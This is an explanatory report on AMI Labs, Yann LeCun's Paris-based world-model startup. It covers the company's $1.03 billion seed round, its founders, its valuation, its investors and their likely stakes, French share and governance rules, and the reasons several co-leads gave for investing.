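# The investors behind AMI Labs' $1.03 billion seed round

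## What is AMI Labs, and how did it come to raise $1.03 billion?

AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is an AI company based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, started it with five co-founders in December 2025, after leaving Meta. The company wants to build world models, AI systems that predict how a situation will change. LeCun presents them as the alternative to the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and its rivals. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, about €890 million, from a group that included Nvidia, Samsung, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Both figures come from AMI Labs' own notice, *Official launch* (2026).

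AMI had no product or revenue when investors bought shares in March, so they were paying for a research idea and the people behind it, without sales to check the price against. The company was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and had about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. The round therefore raised about $86 million per employee. LeCun told the news agency AFP that the first year would go to research and development, that talks with corporate partners might start within six to twelve months, and that "fairly universal intelligent systems" were three to five years away.

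### The founders and the break with Meta

Most people have heard of the company because of LeCun. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, an image-recognition design still used in phone cameras and medical scanners (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He later left Meta after twelve years, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*).

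He is chairman of AMI. AFP calls him non-executive, but Smith and the author's note to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) both give his title as executive chairman, so that is the safer title. He also remains a professor at New York University, so he does not spend all his time on AMI.

Alexandre LeBrun is AMI's chief executive. According to French Tech Journal, he previously founded VirtuOz, which was sold to the software company Nuance, and Wit.ai, which Meta bought in 2015. He later founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors, and remains its chairman and chief AI scientist. Smith reported that Nabla would get first access to AMI's technology, in the hope of building medical systems that US regulators will certify.

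Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, spent twelve years at Meta and rose to vice-president for Europe. Before that, he ran the advertising arm of the French broadcaster TF1 and was chief of staff to the politician Nicolas Sarkozy. The other three founders are scientists. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, studies how machines learn to represent images and has worked at Google DeepMind and FAIR. Pascale Fung, the chief research and innovation officer, was a senior director at FAIR, and Michael Rabbat, the vice-president for world models, directed FAIR's laboratory in Montreal. The French venture capital firm Serena lists the same six founders and posts. LeBrun sold a company to Meta, and the other five founders worked there.

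LeCun's own exit from Meta involved both an intellectual disagreement and office politics. He had long argued that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta invested more and more in them. He had stayed despite that disagreement. Then, in June 2025, Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to head a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. After the reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang instead of Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox (Fortune, 2025).

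Meta's latest language model, Llama 4, had meanwhile fallen short of expectations, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by pushing harder on LLMs and products. LeCun later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's published test results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he added, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview. He was milder with AFP in March, giving the industry's fixation on LLMs as one reason for leaving and saying he still had "a good relationship with Mark Zuckerberg". Both accounts can be true, but the timing suggests that the reorganisation was the trigger, since he had disagreed about the science for years and announced his departure within five months of getting a new boss.

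### World models and JEPA

An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. LeCun grants that this produces useful tools, but objects that much of what a small child knows about the world never gets written down. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, by Dina's account, he argued that a four-year-old has taken in more about the world by looking at it than the largest chatbot gets from all the text on the internet.

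A world model predicts how a situation will unfold. When someone throws a ball across a room, people watching expect it to curve, drop and bounce, and would be startled if it turned into a cube on the way. LeCun used this example in an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board. He said AMI already had prototypes that detect the impossible event when a ball in a video becomes a cube or disappears. This claim comes from a founder describing his own prototypes while announcing a fundraising, but the example shows what he means by common sense.

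He favours a design called JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which he developed at Meta. AMI's work is "a direct continuation of that project", he told AFP. Suppose the training video shows the throw. One neural network, an encoder, turns the opening second into a compressed description, a list of numbers that might capture where the ball is and how fast it is moving. An encoder does the same for the following second. Another network, the predictor, receives only the first description and predicts the second. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the predicted description and the actual one.

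The system doesn't have to draw the next second pixel by pixel, so it can leave out details like the flicker of leaves through a window behind the ball, which is unpredictable and doesn't affect where the ball lands. On its website, AMI promises models capable of "ignoring unpredictable details", a phrase SiliconANGLE repeated in *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). If the ball vanished, the predicted description would differ greatly from the observed one, and a large difference is one way for such a system to flag an event as impossible. A known problem with this approach is that the encoders could give every scene the same description, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Designers have to build in a safeguard against this.

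The predictor can be used for planning if engineers also give it a proposed action. With a robot arm and a cup near the edge of a table, for example, the system can predict the results of several pushes, compare each result with the goal, and choose the push that comes closest. Researchers hope to do the same for a jet engine, a power plant or a patient's organs, according to AFP. That may be one reason manufacturers would want an early look at the technology.

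### From €500 million to €890 million

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Smith reported on 19 December that LeCun was in talks with investors to raise €500 million, then about $586 million, at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, or €3 billion, for a company that had not yet launched. LeCun was also promoting Paris as part of the idea. He told a conference that month that "Silicon Valley is completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI" and that research of his kind had to happen elsewhere.

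By March the sum had grown by 78%, to €890 million, while the headline valuation had stayed at $3.5 billion. This was a seed round, a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and such rounds are usually small. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, ranked AMI's round as the second largest in the world at the time, behind the $2 billion that the American startup Thinking Machines Lab had raised in June 2025. The Decoder called AMI's round the largest ever in Europe.

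The round's five named co-leads are Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions. A co-lead is one of several investors named as heading a round, usually because they helped to set its terms. The title doesn't indicate how much each of them invested. AMI's announcement mentions "other investors and angels across the world" in the same sentence, right after the fifth name, and SiliconANGLE took this to mean that "several unnamed backers" had also led the round. AFP counted five co-leads, which is the more natural reading because a crowd of small investors does not usually set terms.

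Meta is not among the listed investors. Smith reported in December that Meta would not invest but planned a partnership with AMI Labs, and in March The Decoder still described the partnership as expected. Neither account makes clear whether Meta declined shares or LeCun never offered them.

### What the $3.5 billion refers to

A startup's valuation comes in two versions, and the press mixed them up. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. For AMI:

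- Post-money valuation: $3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion
- New investors' share: $1.03 billion ÷ $4.53 billion = about 22.7%

If AMI had 3,500 shares before the round, each worth $1 million, it would raise $1.03 billion by selling investors 1,030 new shares at the same price. The investors would then hold 1,030 of the 4,530 shares. The earlier owners' stake would fall from 100% to 77.3%, but the company would have $1.03 billion more in cash.

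AMI was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money was added. The best evidence comes from Gide, a law firm that advised several of the leading investors and describes the deal as "based on a $3.5 billion pre-money valuation". Bloomberg, AFP, The Decoder and Fortune agree, and the research firm Sacra gives a post-money figure of about $4.5 billion in *AMI Labs*. SiliconANGLE wrote on the day of the announcement that AMI "is now valued at $3.5 billion", which wrongly reads as the value after the round. If that figure included the new money, AMI would have been worth only $2.47 billion beforehand and the investors would own 29.4% of it.

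The 22.7% figure assumes that all the money bought new shares. Founders sometimes sell a few of their own shares in a round and keep the cash. If $100 million of the $1.03 billion had gone to founders this way, AMI would have received $930 million, its post-money valuation would have been $4.43 billion, and the investors would hold about 23.3%. A founder sale of roughly that size would therefore change the estimate only slightly.

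The December target is also ambiguous, because Smith did not specify whether the $3.5 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, LeCun had planned to sell about 14% of the company and sold far more of it at the same price. If it was post-money, he had planned to sell about 17%, and the share price rose by a fifth between December and March. Either way, the founders gave up a larger part of AMI than they had first proposed. Strong demand would explain that, as would a decision that the research needed more money than they had thought, and the published figures are consistent with both.

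### What a stake can reveal

Venture investors routinely buy shares in companies they expect to fail, so Nvidia's investment in AMI doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia thinks world models will work. Suppose an investor gave AMI a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $50 billion and thought it would otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the years of waiting and the dilution from later share sales, the expected value is $5 billion, which is more than the $4.53 billion price. Buying therefore makes sense on paper, even though this investor believes AMI will probably end up worthless.

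How much a stake reveals about an investor's beliefs depends on how large it was for that investor. At the March price, $20 million buys 0.44% of AMI. That sum is 5% of a $400 million venture fund, and the fund's partners will have argued about investing it. For a corporation with $50 billion in cash, it is 0.04% of that cash, and the corporation could invest it even if hardly anyone there believed in AMI. AMI did not publish what each backer paid, so in most cases the size of the stake is a range or a guess.

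AMI Labs had no product on sale, but an investor could have learned things outsiders didn't know by seeing the prototypes, employing scientists able to judge them, or having worked with the founders before. Earlier work with the founders is hard to interpret as a reason for investing. A fund that had backed LeBrun in an earlier company has useful knowledge of how he behaves when things go badly, but it may also just like him or want a place in whatever he does next.

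Some investors may gain more than shares. A chipmaker may win a customer, a manufacturer may get an early look at a technology, and a state fund may bring a research office to its own city. These benefits can justify investing even if world models never outperform LLMs. An investor that can profit only from its shares has more reason to care whether AMI succeeds, although it could also do well by selling them later to a more optimistic buyer.

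Meta did not invest in AMI, but its absence is only weak evidence against world models. It looks like a bad sign because few outsiders can have known more about the work, since JEPA came out of Meta's laboratory and most of the founders had worked for Meta. But a partnership could let Meta follow the research without buying shares, the company had just spent $14.3 billion on a different plan, and LeCun may not have wanted his former employer as a part-owner. A token stake from a company hoping for early access would be similarly weak evidence in favour of world models.

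## Who invested, how much did each pay, and what control did they get?

AMI named its investors but did not disclose what any of them paid. Its launch notice, posted in AMI's *Updates* (2026), lists them in three groups: the five co-leads, "long-term global investors and strategic backers", and "additional significant participation". The table follows the same grouping and order. Most of the countries and investor types come from The French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*, a running list of AMI's backers and staff. A corporate venture arm is a large company's unit for buying stakes in startups, a family holding manages and invests one family's wealth, and an angel is a person who invests their own money.

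| Group | Investor | Country | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | Cathay Innovation | France, with offices worldwide | Venture capital firm |
| | Greycroft | United States | Venture capital firm |
| | Hiro Capital | United Kingdom and Luxembourg | Venture capital firm |
| | HV Capital | Germany | Venture capital firm |
| | Bezos Expeditions | United States | Jeff Bezos's investment office |
| Long-term and strategic backers | Toyota Ventures | United States and Japan | Corporate venture arm of Toyota |
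| | New Legacy Ventures | Not given | Venture capital firm |
| | Temasek | Singapore | State investor |
| | SBVA | South Korea | Venture capital firm, formerly SoftBank Ventures Asia |
| | Nvidia | United States | Chipmaker |
| | Mark Cuban | United States | Angel |
| | Association Familiale Mulliez | France | Family holding (Auchan, Decathlon) |
| | Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault | France | Family holding (aviation, defence) |
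| | Sea | Singapore | Internet company (Shopee, Garena) |
| | Alpha Intelligence Capital | International | Venture capital firm |
| Additional significant participation | Eric Schmidt | United States | Angel, former head of Google |
| | Aglaé Lab | France | Venture fund linked to the luxury group LVMH |
| | ZEBOX Ventures | France | Corporate venture arm of the shipping group CMA CGM |
| | Artémis | France | Family holding of the Pinaults (Kering) |
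| | Xavier Niel | France | Angel, founder of the telecoms company Free |
| | Publicis Groupe | France | Advertising company |
| | Samsung | South Korea | Electronics company |
| | Bpifrance Digital Venture | France | Fund of the state investment bank |
| | Jim Breyer | United States | Angel, early Facebook investor |
| | Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee | United Kingdom | Angels; he invented the World Wide Web |
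| | Mark Leslie | United States | Angel |

Nine of the 26 entries are French, more than from any other country, but Cathay is the only French co-lead and six of the nine are in the last group. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi-Based Shorooq Invests in French AMI Labs* places Cathay in San Francisco, so its nationality is debatable. Bloomberg specifies that the Samsung investor is Samsung Electronics, the group's phone and chip maker.

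AMI never said that it ranked the three groups of investors by how much they paid. "Co-lead" describes a role in the deal, "strategic" describes a motive, and "significant" probably describes a sum. Samsung is rich enough that it could easily have paid more than some of the firms listed above it.

### Counting the other investors

The French Tech Journal found many backers that AMI didn't name. Its tracker has 71 entries: 11 corporate investors, 22 venture capital firms and 38 angel investors. All 11 corporate investors appear in AMI's notice, but only nine of the venture firms do.

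Some of the missing firms announced their own part in the deal. C4 Ventures did so on its website. Michael Stothard of the London seed fund firstminute capital wrote in *Why we backed Yann LeCun’s $1B seed* that his fund normally backs founders raising $2 million to $3 million. The investment group Rockaway Capital reported in *United Founders part of a historic milestone* (2026) that a fund in its portfolio had also joined.

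The figure of 71 is too high a count of separate investors. Jeff Bezos appears both as an angel and as Bezos Expeditions. Six venture partners are listed separately from their funds, including Jonathan Userovici of Headline and Bilal Baloch of the Abu Dhabi firm Shorooq. The Berners-Lees invested jointly but count as two, and three people who invested together through a small fund called Better Angle count as three. Merging the entries that look like duplicates leaves about 60.

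That merging probably goes too far, because some partners also invested their own money. The French Tech Journal, for example, describes Sam Endacott as a personal investor alongside firstminute, and Briac Lescure's angel investment as separate from that of daphni, the French venture firm where he is a partner. The tracker also probably misses anyone who invested without disclosing it. The French Tech Journal's *AMI* (19 March 2026) put the total at 67 "so far", a reasonable working figure.

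"Corporate" is also a loose label, because the 11 include two state investors, Temasek and Bpifrance, and the three French family holdings. The other six are businesses that might buy or use AMI's technology: Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota, Sea, Publicis and CMA CGM.

### The two known amounts

Only two investors have a published figure. Luke Alvarez, who runs Hiro Capital, gave his firm's investment as around €50 million in Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing*. In its own press release, SBVA (2026) announced a commitment of €30 million. Measured against the €890 million round, and against the 22.7% of the company that the new investors bought together, the sums are:

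- Hiro Capital: €50 million ÷ €890 million = 5.6% of the round, or about 1.3% of AMI
- SBVA: €30 million ÷ €890 million = 3.4% of the round, or about 0.8% of AMI

Together they supplied 9% of the money and own about 2% of the company. The other €810 million has no published breakdown. The ownership percentages exclude any shares AMI has set aside for employees, which would make each investor's stake slightly smaller.

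Hiro's €50 million was the first investment from its third fund, which is meant to reach at least €500 million and to invest between €5 million and €50 million at a time. Hiro therefore invested the maximum in its range, and up to a tenth of the planned fund, in a company without a product. It was still raising the fund when Alvarez spoke, so the investment may have been a much larger share of the cash Hiro had.

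SBVA's commitment is harder to judge because the firm split it between three funds and didn't say how much came from each. One of them, the new Alpha AI Architecture Fund, has the Korean companies Coupang and Doosan among its limited partners, the investors that put money into a venture fund and let its managers choose the companies. Some of their money may therefore be in AMI, although neither is on AMI's investor list. For every venture firm in the table, AMI's shareholder list would name the fund but not its limited partners.

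There are only hints of how much investors other than these two put in. The French entrepreneur Adrien Aumont called AMI his biggest angel investment but did not give the amount. Resonance, a French venture firm in the tracker, has a €50 million fund, which is about the size of Hiro's investment.

If each of the five co-leads had paid as much as Hiro, together they would have supplied €250 million, or 28% of the round, and the other investors would have supplied the remaining €640 million. Filling the whole round would take almost 18 investments of Hiro's size. AMI named 20 institutions, and the angels and small seed funds probably did not add much. So either nearly every institution paid about as much as Hiro, or a few paid much more. The second seems more likely, because SBVA paid less than Hiro and the list includes Temasek, Nvidia and Bezos's investment office, but no published source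 shows which institutions paid more.

### Why an oversubscribed round was 94% full

Hiro Capital (2026) called the round "heavily oversubscribed" on the day of the announcement. Nine days later the French Tech Journal, citing AMI's company filings, reported that the round was only about 94% filled, "most likely for technical reasons".

A round is oversubscribed when investors ask for more shares than the company wants to sell. A French company's filings record how many shares investors later formally took up. The Legal 500's *France*, a guide to the country's venture capital law, describes how a company issues the shares. The company's president writes a report on the planned share issue, and the shareholders approve it. Each investor then signs a subscription form and transfers the money to the company's bank account. The president records the result, and the company files the shareholders'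 resolutions and its amended by-laws with the public registry.

With more than 60 investors across several continents, some forms or transfers could easily arrive late. Six per cent of $1.03 billion is about $62 million, so one large investor could account for the whole gap. If that money never came, AMI received about $968 million and the new investors own 21.7% of the company instead of 22.7%.

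The shareholders may instead have authorised more shares than AMI expected to sell. If the announced $1.03 billion was 94% of the authorised maximum, that maximum was about $1.1 billion and AMI raised all the money it announced.

French law lets a company close a share issue that falls short by limiting it to the amount investors have subscribed, unless the shareholders have decided otherwise. In one common case, subscriptions must reach at least three quarters of the planned amount, according to the text in French Business Law's *Article L225-134 of the French Commercial code*. A board can also reduce the issue automatically, but only when less than 3% of the shares are left over. If this rule governed AMI's share issue, the 6% gap would have been too large for an automatic reduction, but the company could still have closed at 94% without finding another buyer, because that is well above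 the three-quarters minimum.

A shortage of willing investors is the least likely explanation. AMI was seeking €500 million in December and announced €890 million in March, which is difficult without plenty of them. Hiro did have an interest in making the deal sound hard to get into, since it was raising its own fund.

The speed of the deal also suggests strong demand. AMI closed the round in two and a half weeks, according to the French Tech Journal. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* puts the usual time in France at one to two months from the signing of the term sheet, the short document that sets out the main conditions. The law firm Gide, which wrote that guide's French chapter, also advised several of AMI's American and European investors, using three separate teams. Jones Day represented AMI in setting up the company and in the round, according to the firm's *Advanced Machine Intelligence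 raises record $1.03 billion financing round*.

The two and a half weeks probably cover only the formal stage. LeCun had been talking to investors since December at the latest, and the tracker dates Lescure's angel investment to January. The lawyers also had less than usual to check, because a three-month-old company has few contracts, employees or accounts. Investors would still have wanted to know who owned the research the founders had begun at Meta.

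### The shares with ten votes

The founders and any other early owners kept 77.3% of AMI's shares after the round. With one vote per share, they could pass even decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The French Tech Journal found that the founders kept strong control, which would not require special voting rights.

AMI began in December 2025 as PengyouCo, with €10,000 of capital. That month it adopted articles of association that divided 1,000,000 shares into ordinary shares and "SP preference shares" with ten votes each, according to a timeline from The French Tech Journal. Its legal form, the *société par actions simplifiée*, gives owners wide freedom to distribute power this way. The timeline doesn't show how many ten-vote shares exist or who holds them, though the founders are the most likely holders.

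Suppose those shares made up 20% of the total. For every 100 shares in the company:

- 20 ten-vote shares × 10 = 200 votes
- 80 ordinary shares × 1 = 80 votes
- 200 ÷ 280 = 71% of the votes

The new investors would hold 22.7 of the 100 shares, with one vote per share, and have about 8% of the votes. Holders of the special class could outvote everyone else with a little over 9% of all shares.

These rights would matter most in later rounds. If AMI sold 20% of itself to new investors in each of two more rounds, those who owned shares before the seed round would fall from 77.3% of the company to 49.5%. A class of shares with ten votes each that began at 20% of the company would shrink to 12.8%, but would still carry about 59% of the votes. AMI expects to spend years on research before it has much to sell, so further large rounds are likely, and an investor joining in March had good reason to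 ask about this class.

It is uncertain whether the share class survived the rewriting of the articles in March. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, refreshed on 12 October 2026, still lists the class and records no later change. That is weak evidence, because a timeline would keep an entry for December 2025 even if the company had since abolished the shares. As the 77.3% shows, "strong founder control" would be an equally accurate description whether or not the class still exists. The March by-laws, which French companies have to file publicly, would settle the question.

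No single investor is close to control in either case. France requires investors from outside the European Economic Area to get the economy ministry's permission before acquiring more than 25% of the votes in a company in a strategic sector, according to the Legal 500. All the new investors together hold less than that.

### What "standard protections" usually means

Investors who can't outvote the founders rely on contractual protections. The French Tech Journal reported that AMI gave its investors standard ones, and the Chambers guide describes what is normal in France, though AMI's terms may differ. Most of those terms would be in the shareholders' agreement, which stays private, but companies sometimes copy particular rights into the public by-laws to make them easier to enforce.

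The most valuable protection is usually the liquidation preference, which lets investors get their money back before other shareholders if the company closes or is sold. In the most common French version, investors receive either what they paid or their percentage of the proceeds, whichever is larger. French practice is to first set aside a small part of the proceeds for all shareholders, often 1% to 10%. Suppose AMI spent $300 million and then shut down with $730 million left. Without a preference, the new investors would get 22.7% of that, about $166 million, or 16 cents for each dollar they put in. With one, they would get nearly all of it, up to 71 cents on the dollar.

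The same clause would help the investors if a larger company bought AMI cheaply to hire its researchers. In a $2 billion sale, they would get $1.03 billion instead of the $455 million their stake alone would give them. The preference stops mattering if AMI sells for more than $4.53 billion, its value right after the round, because their stake would then be worth more than they paid.

The liquidation preference makes the investments weaker evidence that the investors believe in world models. An investor who expects AMI either to reach $50 billion or to fail needs a chance of success above 9% to justify investing if failure would return nothing. If the preference would recover 40 cents on the dollar, a chance of about 6% is enough.

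A second common protection, the ratchet, gives investors extra shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price, usually within two to five years. French deals generally use a weighted average, which compensates investors for only part of the fall. In the same example as before, AMI has 4,530 shares that cost $1 million each in March, and Hiro owns 58 of them. If AMI then raised $500 million by selling 1,000 new shares at $500,000 each, the usual weighted-average formula would lower Hiro's purchase price to about $910,000 a share and give it roughly six extra shares. A full ratchet would lower the price to $500,000 and give Hiro 58 extra shares instead of six. In both cases, the founders and other holders without this protection would end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

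Investors can usually also keep their percentage by buying part of any later share issue, but this right is useful only if they have more money to invest. If AMI Labs later raised $2 billion, Hiro would need to invest about $26 million to keep its 1.3%.

Vetoes are the protections that come closest to control. The founders run the company, but major investors can commonly block the annual budget, large purchases, the founders' pay, asset sales and deals with related parties. A deal between AMI and Nabla would clearly fall into the last group, because LeBrun is also chairman of Nabla, which expects first access to AMI's technology. Under the usual French terms, investors could insist on approving what Nabla pays for it.

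Shareholders' agreements normally also cover what happens when a founder leaves. They can restrict founders from joining a competitor or hiring away staff, and may let the remaining owners buy back a departing founder's shares, sometimes at a steep discount. Since AMI's investors were paying mainly for a few researchers, these clauses may matter more to them than a veto over the budget.

Probably only the larger investors have all of these rights. In a typical French deal, the founders and major investors sign the main agreement, while small investors sign a shorter one. The shorter agreement lets small investors sell on the same terms if the main owners sell, and forces them to sell if the required majority accepts an offer for the whole company. Most of the angels in AMI's round probably signed this kind of agreement, so they would share in any profit but have almost no control over the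 company.

The French Tech Journal lists Dana Settle, co-founder and managing partner of Greycroft, as a member of AMI's board. She is the only investor known to have a seat, which gives her regular information about the company and a vote on its main decisions. French agreements often require the majority approving a sensitive decision to include the investors' director, so the investors may also exercise their vetoes through her.

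Hiro may also want a board seat. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who worked with LeCun at Meta, is now a partner at Hiro. Alvarez told Tech.eu that Clegg would "in due course" join the boards of companies in Hiro's portfolio, but Alvarez didn't say whether AMI would be one of them.

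## Why did the five co-leads invest?

Four of the five co-leads are venture capital firms, and the fifth, Bezos Expeditions, manages Jeff Bezos's own money. The four firms don't make chips or cars, so they had less use for AMI's technology than Nvidia or Toyota did and depended more on the shares gaining value.

A venture firm typically spreads each fund over a few dozen startups and expects a few big successes to pay for many failures. Seed investors therefore usually want a company that could grow at least tenfold. For its March shares to rise that much, AMI would have to be worth about $45 billion, or about $71 billion if it also sold a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds. Most startups without a product compensate for the risk by selling their first shares cheaply, but AMI didn't, so a co-lead needed a strong reason to accept the price.

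### Greycroft

Greycroft is a New York venture firm that manages more than $2 billion, according to the French Tech Journal's tracker. Its co-founder Dana Settle, who sits on AMI's board, and her colleague Conor Deveney explained the investment in *Investing in AMI* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. They wrote that much of the real world "does not behave like language". Sensors and moving machines produce a continuous stream of noisy data, and software working with it needs memory and some understanding of cause and effect. Settle and Deveney expect AMI's models to be used in industrial systems, robotics and manufacturing.

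Greycroft then says that it believes in AMI's thesis, but that this argument wasn't its main reason for investing: "our conviction stems from the dynamism of this ambitious team". Seed investors often say this, with good reason, because a young company's plans tend to change while its founders stay. Greycroft's investment is therefore better evidence about LeCun and LeBrun than about JEPA, which the post never mentions.

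The post is most specific about LeBrun, who impressed the firm in an early meeting with his "commercial discipline" and the order in which he planned to turn research into products. That would matter to investors because LeCun, the chairman, can attract researchers but expects to spend years on science, and the company needs someone to decide when to start selling.

Settle and Deveney mention no earlier tie to the founders, and they describe meeting LeBrun as if they were getting to know him, so Greycroft looks like a fairly independent judge. It is less clear how much the firm risked. If it invested about as much as Hiro, roughly $58 million, it put in just under 3% of the money it manages, though possibly a much larger part of one fund. The board seat may be a better sign of commitment than the cash, because a managing partner has time for only a limited number of boards.

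The post doesn't explain why Greycroft accepted the price. One plausible reason is that a firm that waited for a product might not have been able to invest later. AMI had more willing buyers than shares, and existing investors usually have the right to buy part of the next issue.

### HV Capital

The Munich firm HV Capital made a more political argument. In its *World Models*, partner Alexander Joël-Carbonell writes that robots work well at tasks they have been programmed for but struggle in unfamiliar surroundings. A world model might help them cope with a new street or an unexpected event. He then argues that frontier AI from Berlin, London and Paris is Europe's chance to act as "a counterbalance to the US and Asia", and says world models "feel like a predominantly European phenomenon".

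AMI is a doubtful example of that. The French Tech Journal's tracker gives a location for 13 members of AMI's team. Five work in New York, four in Paris, two in Singapore and one in Montreal, while LeCun divides his time between Paris and New York. Joël-Carbonell also describes European researchers coming home from big American companies. Li Jing, the only former OpenAI researcher on the list, runs the first stage of model training and is in New York. The list is short and incomplete, but it shows an international company with its headquarters in Paris.

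HV invests in European startups, so it gains if founders and investors believe that Europe leads in world models. Investing in the continent's largest seed round helps spread that belief, and HV keeps some of the benefit even if AMI disappoints. The firm has not published how much it invested or the size of the fund it used.

HV also knew LeBrun before AMI existed. In June 2025 it led a $70 million financing of Nabla, his medical AI company, while he was its chief executive, so by investing in AMI it was partly backing him a second time. HV's article on AMI describes Nabla but doesn't mention that investment.

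HV's best argument is about the staff. Joël-Carbonell says that AMI's researchers left "excellent compensation packages" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook and are "not doing this for the money". Their decision to join would be decent evidence that the work is promising, because they understand the science better than most investors do and can take only one full-time job, whereas a fund can own shares in thirty companies. The evidence would be stronger if HV had said what AMI pays them, since a company with $1 billion in the bank can offer good salaries and its shares may be worth a lot.

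### Bezos Expeditions

The Next Web (2026) reported that Bezos Expeditions makes Bezos's personal investments. It is separate from Amazon, which does not appear on AMI's investor list. Because the money is his own, the office has no limited partners to repay, whereas venture funds usually have to return cash after about ten years. A patient investor is useful to a company that expects a long period of research.

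The amount Bezos Expeditions paid is unpublished, but a later deal suggests a scale. In June 2026 Bezos put close to $100 million into Flourish, a startup developing AI inspired by the human brain, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Family Office Accelerates AI Bets*. The same sum would have bought about 2.2% of AMI. iiab.live's *Bezos Expeditions*, an old copy of a Wikipedia entry, puts the office's assets at $107.8 billion in 2020. That figure is dated and may be an estimate of Bezos's whole fortune, but $100 million is less than a thousandth of it, so he could invest that much without strong conviction.

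Bezos has committed far more to Prometheus, a company he runs jointly with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj. It aims to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools for designing and testing physical products. Bezos was the largest backer of its $6.2 billion Series A round, which was six times the size of AMI's seed round. In June 2026, Prometheus raised another $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). Bezos told CNBC (2026) that Prometheus takes up "the bulk of my time".

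The co-leads' announcements contain no comment from Bezos about AMI, so his reasons have to be inferred from his other statements and investments. In the CNBC interview, he gave a version of LeCun's argument about children, saying that he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast. He thinks language models are good at knowledge work but that engineering requires other kinds of data. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that Prometheus creates much of that data itself and gets some from manufacturers. Its founders want engineers to be able to simulate a product's physics, and even its manufacturing, before building a prototype.

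AMI could help with this. A world model that predicted how a turbine blade behaves under stress would save an engineer many tests, and jet engines are among the systems LeCun hopes to model. Bezos also told CNBC that he may buy parts of industrial companies and improve them with Prometheus's tools. Those businesses could become AMI customers too. The two companies have not announced a deal, and they could just as easily become rivals.

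Prometheus was already moving quickly by the autumn. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Such A Funny Idea* that Bezos said in November its tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work he thought would take 10 to 20 people several months. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) reports in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* that the company had grown from about 150 employees in June to about 250, and that Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin was testing its tools on two projects. If Prometheus can do this work with its own methods, it may not need AMI's.

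Bezos has also invested in many robotics companies. Bezos Expeditions' website has an undated list of 31 selected investments, seven of which are in robotics: Collaborative Robotics, Field AI, Figure, Generalist AI, Physical Intelligence, RIVR and Skild AI. Several of these stakes came before AMI. In August 2025 Bezos Expeditions joined a $405 million financing of Field AI, which makes AI for industrial robots. Temasek and Nvidia's venture arm also invested, and Samsung had done so earlier, according to Intel Capital's *FieldAI Announces Over $400M in Funds Raised to Advance Embodied AI* (2025). All three later backed AMI. In November 2025 Bezos added to his stake in Physical Intelligence, which develops software that helps robots learn tasks, at a $5.6 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025).

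Bezos kept investing after AMI. Family Wealth Report (2026) ranked Bezos Expeditions as the year's most active family investment office, with eight direct investments so far. In June, three months after co-leading AMI's round, Bezos Expeditions put more money into Generalist and joined a $320 million round for General Intuition, which takes a different approach to world models by training them on clips of people playing video games. General Intuition was valued at $2.3 billion, about half of AMI's valuation.

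Bezos's investment in AMI looks like one part of a broad bet on AI for the physical world. He only needs to think that LeCun's design might win, even if he doesn't think it's the best. His office has probably learned a lot from seeing so many companies in the field, so its interest in the field is more persuasive than its choice of AMI. Co-leading suggests more involvement than joining a round led by others, but no published account describes what the office did to be named a co-lead.

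Bezos also has a conflict of interest, because he runs another company that wants some of the same researchers as AMI. Large investors usually receive regular reports on a company's finances and plans, though AMI may have limited what his office can see or pass on. He has no known seat on AMI's board, which reduces the problem.

### Cathay Innovation

Cathay Innovation, the venture business of the investment group Cathay Capital, had worked with AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, for years and had backed him at Nabla "from the early days". Denis Barrier, Cathay Innovation's co-founder and chief executive, said in Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) that when the two sides first discussed AMI, "it wasn’t a pitch" and felt like a conversation between partners who trusted each other.

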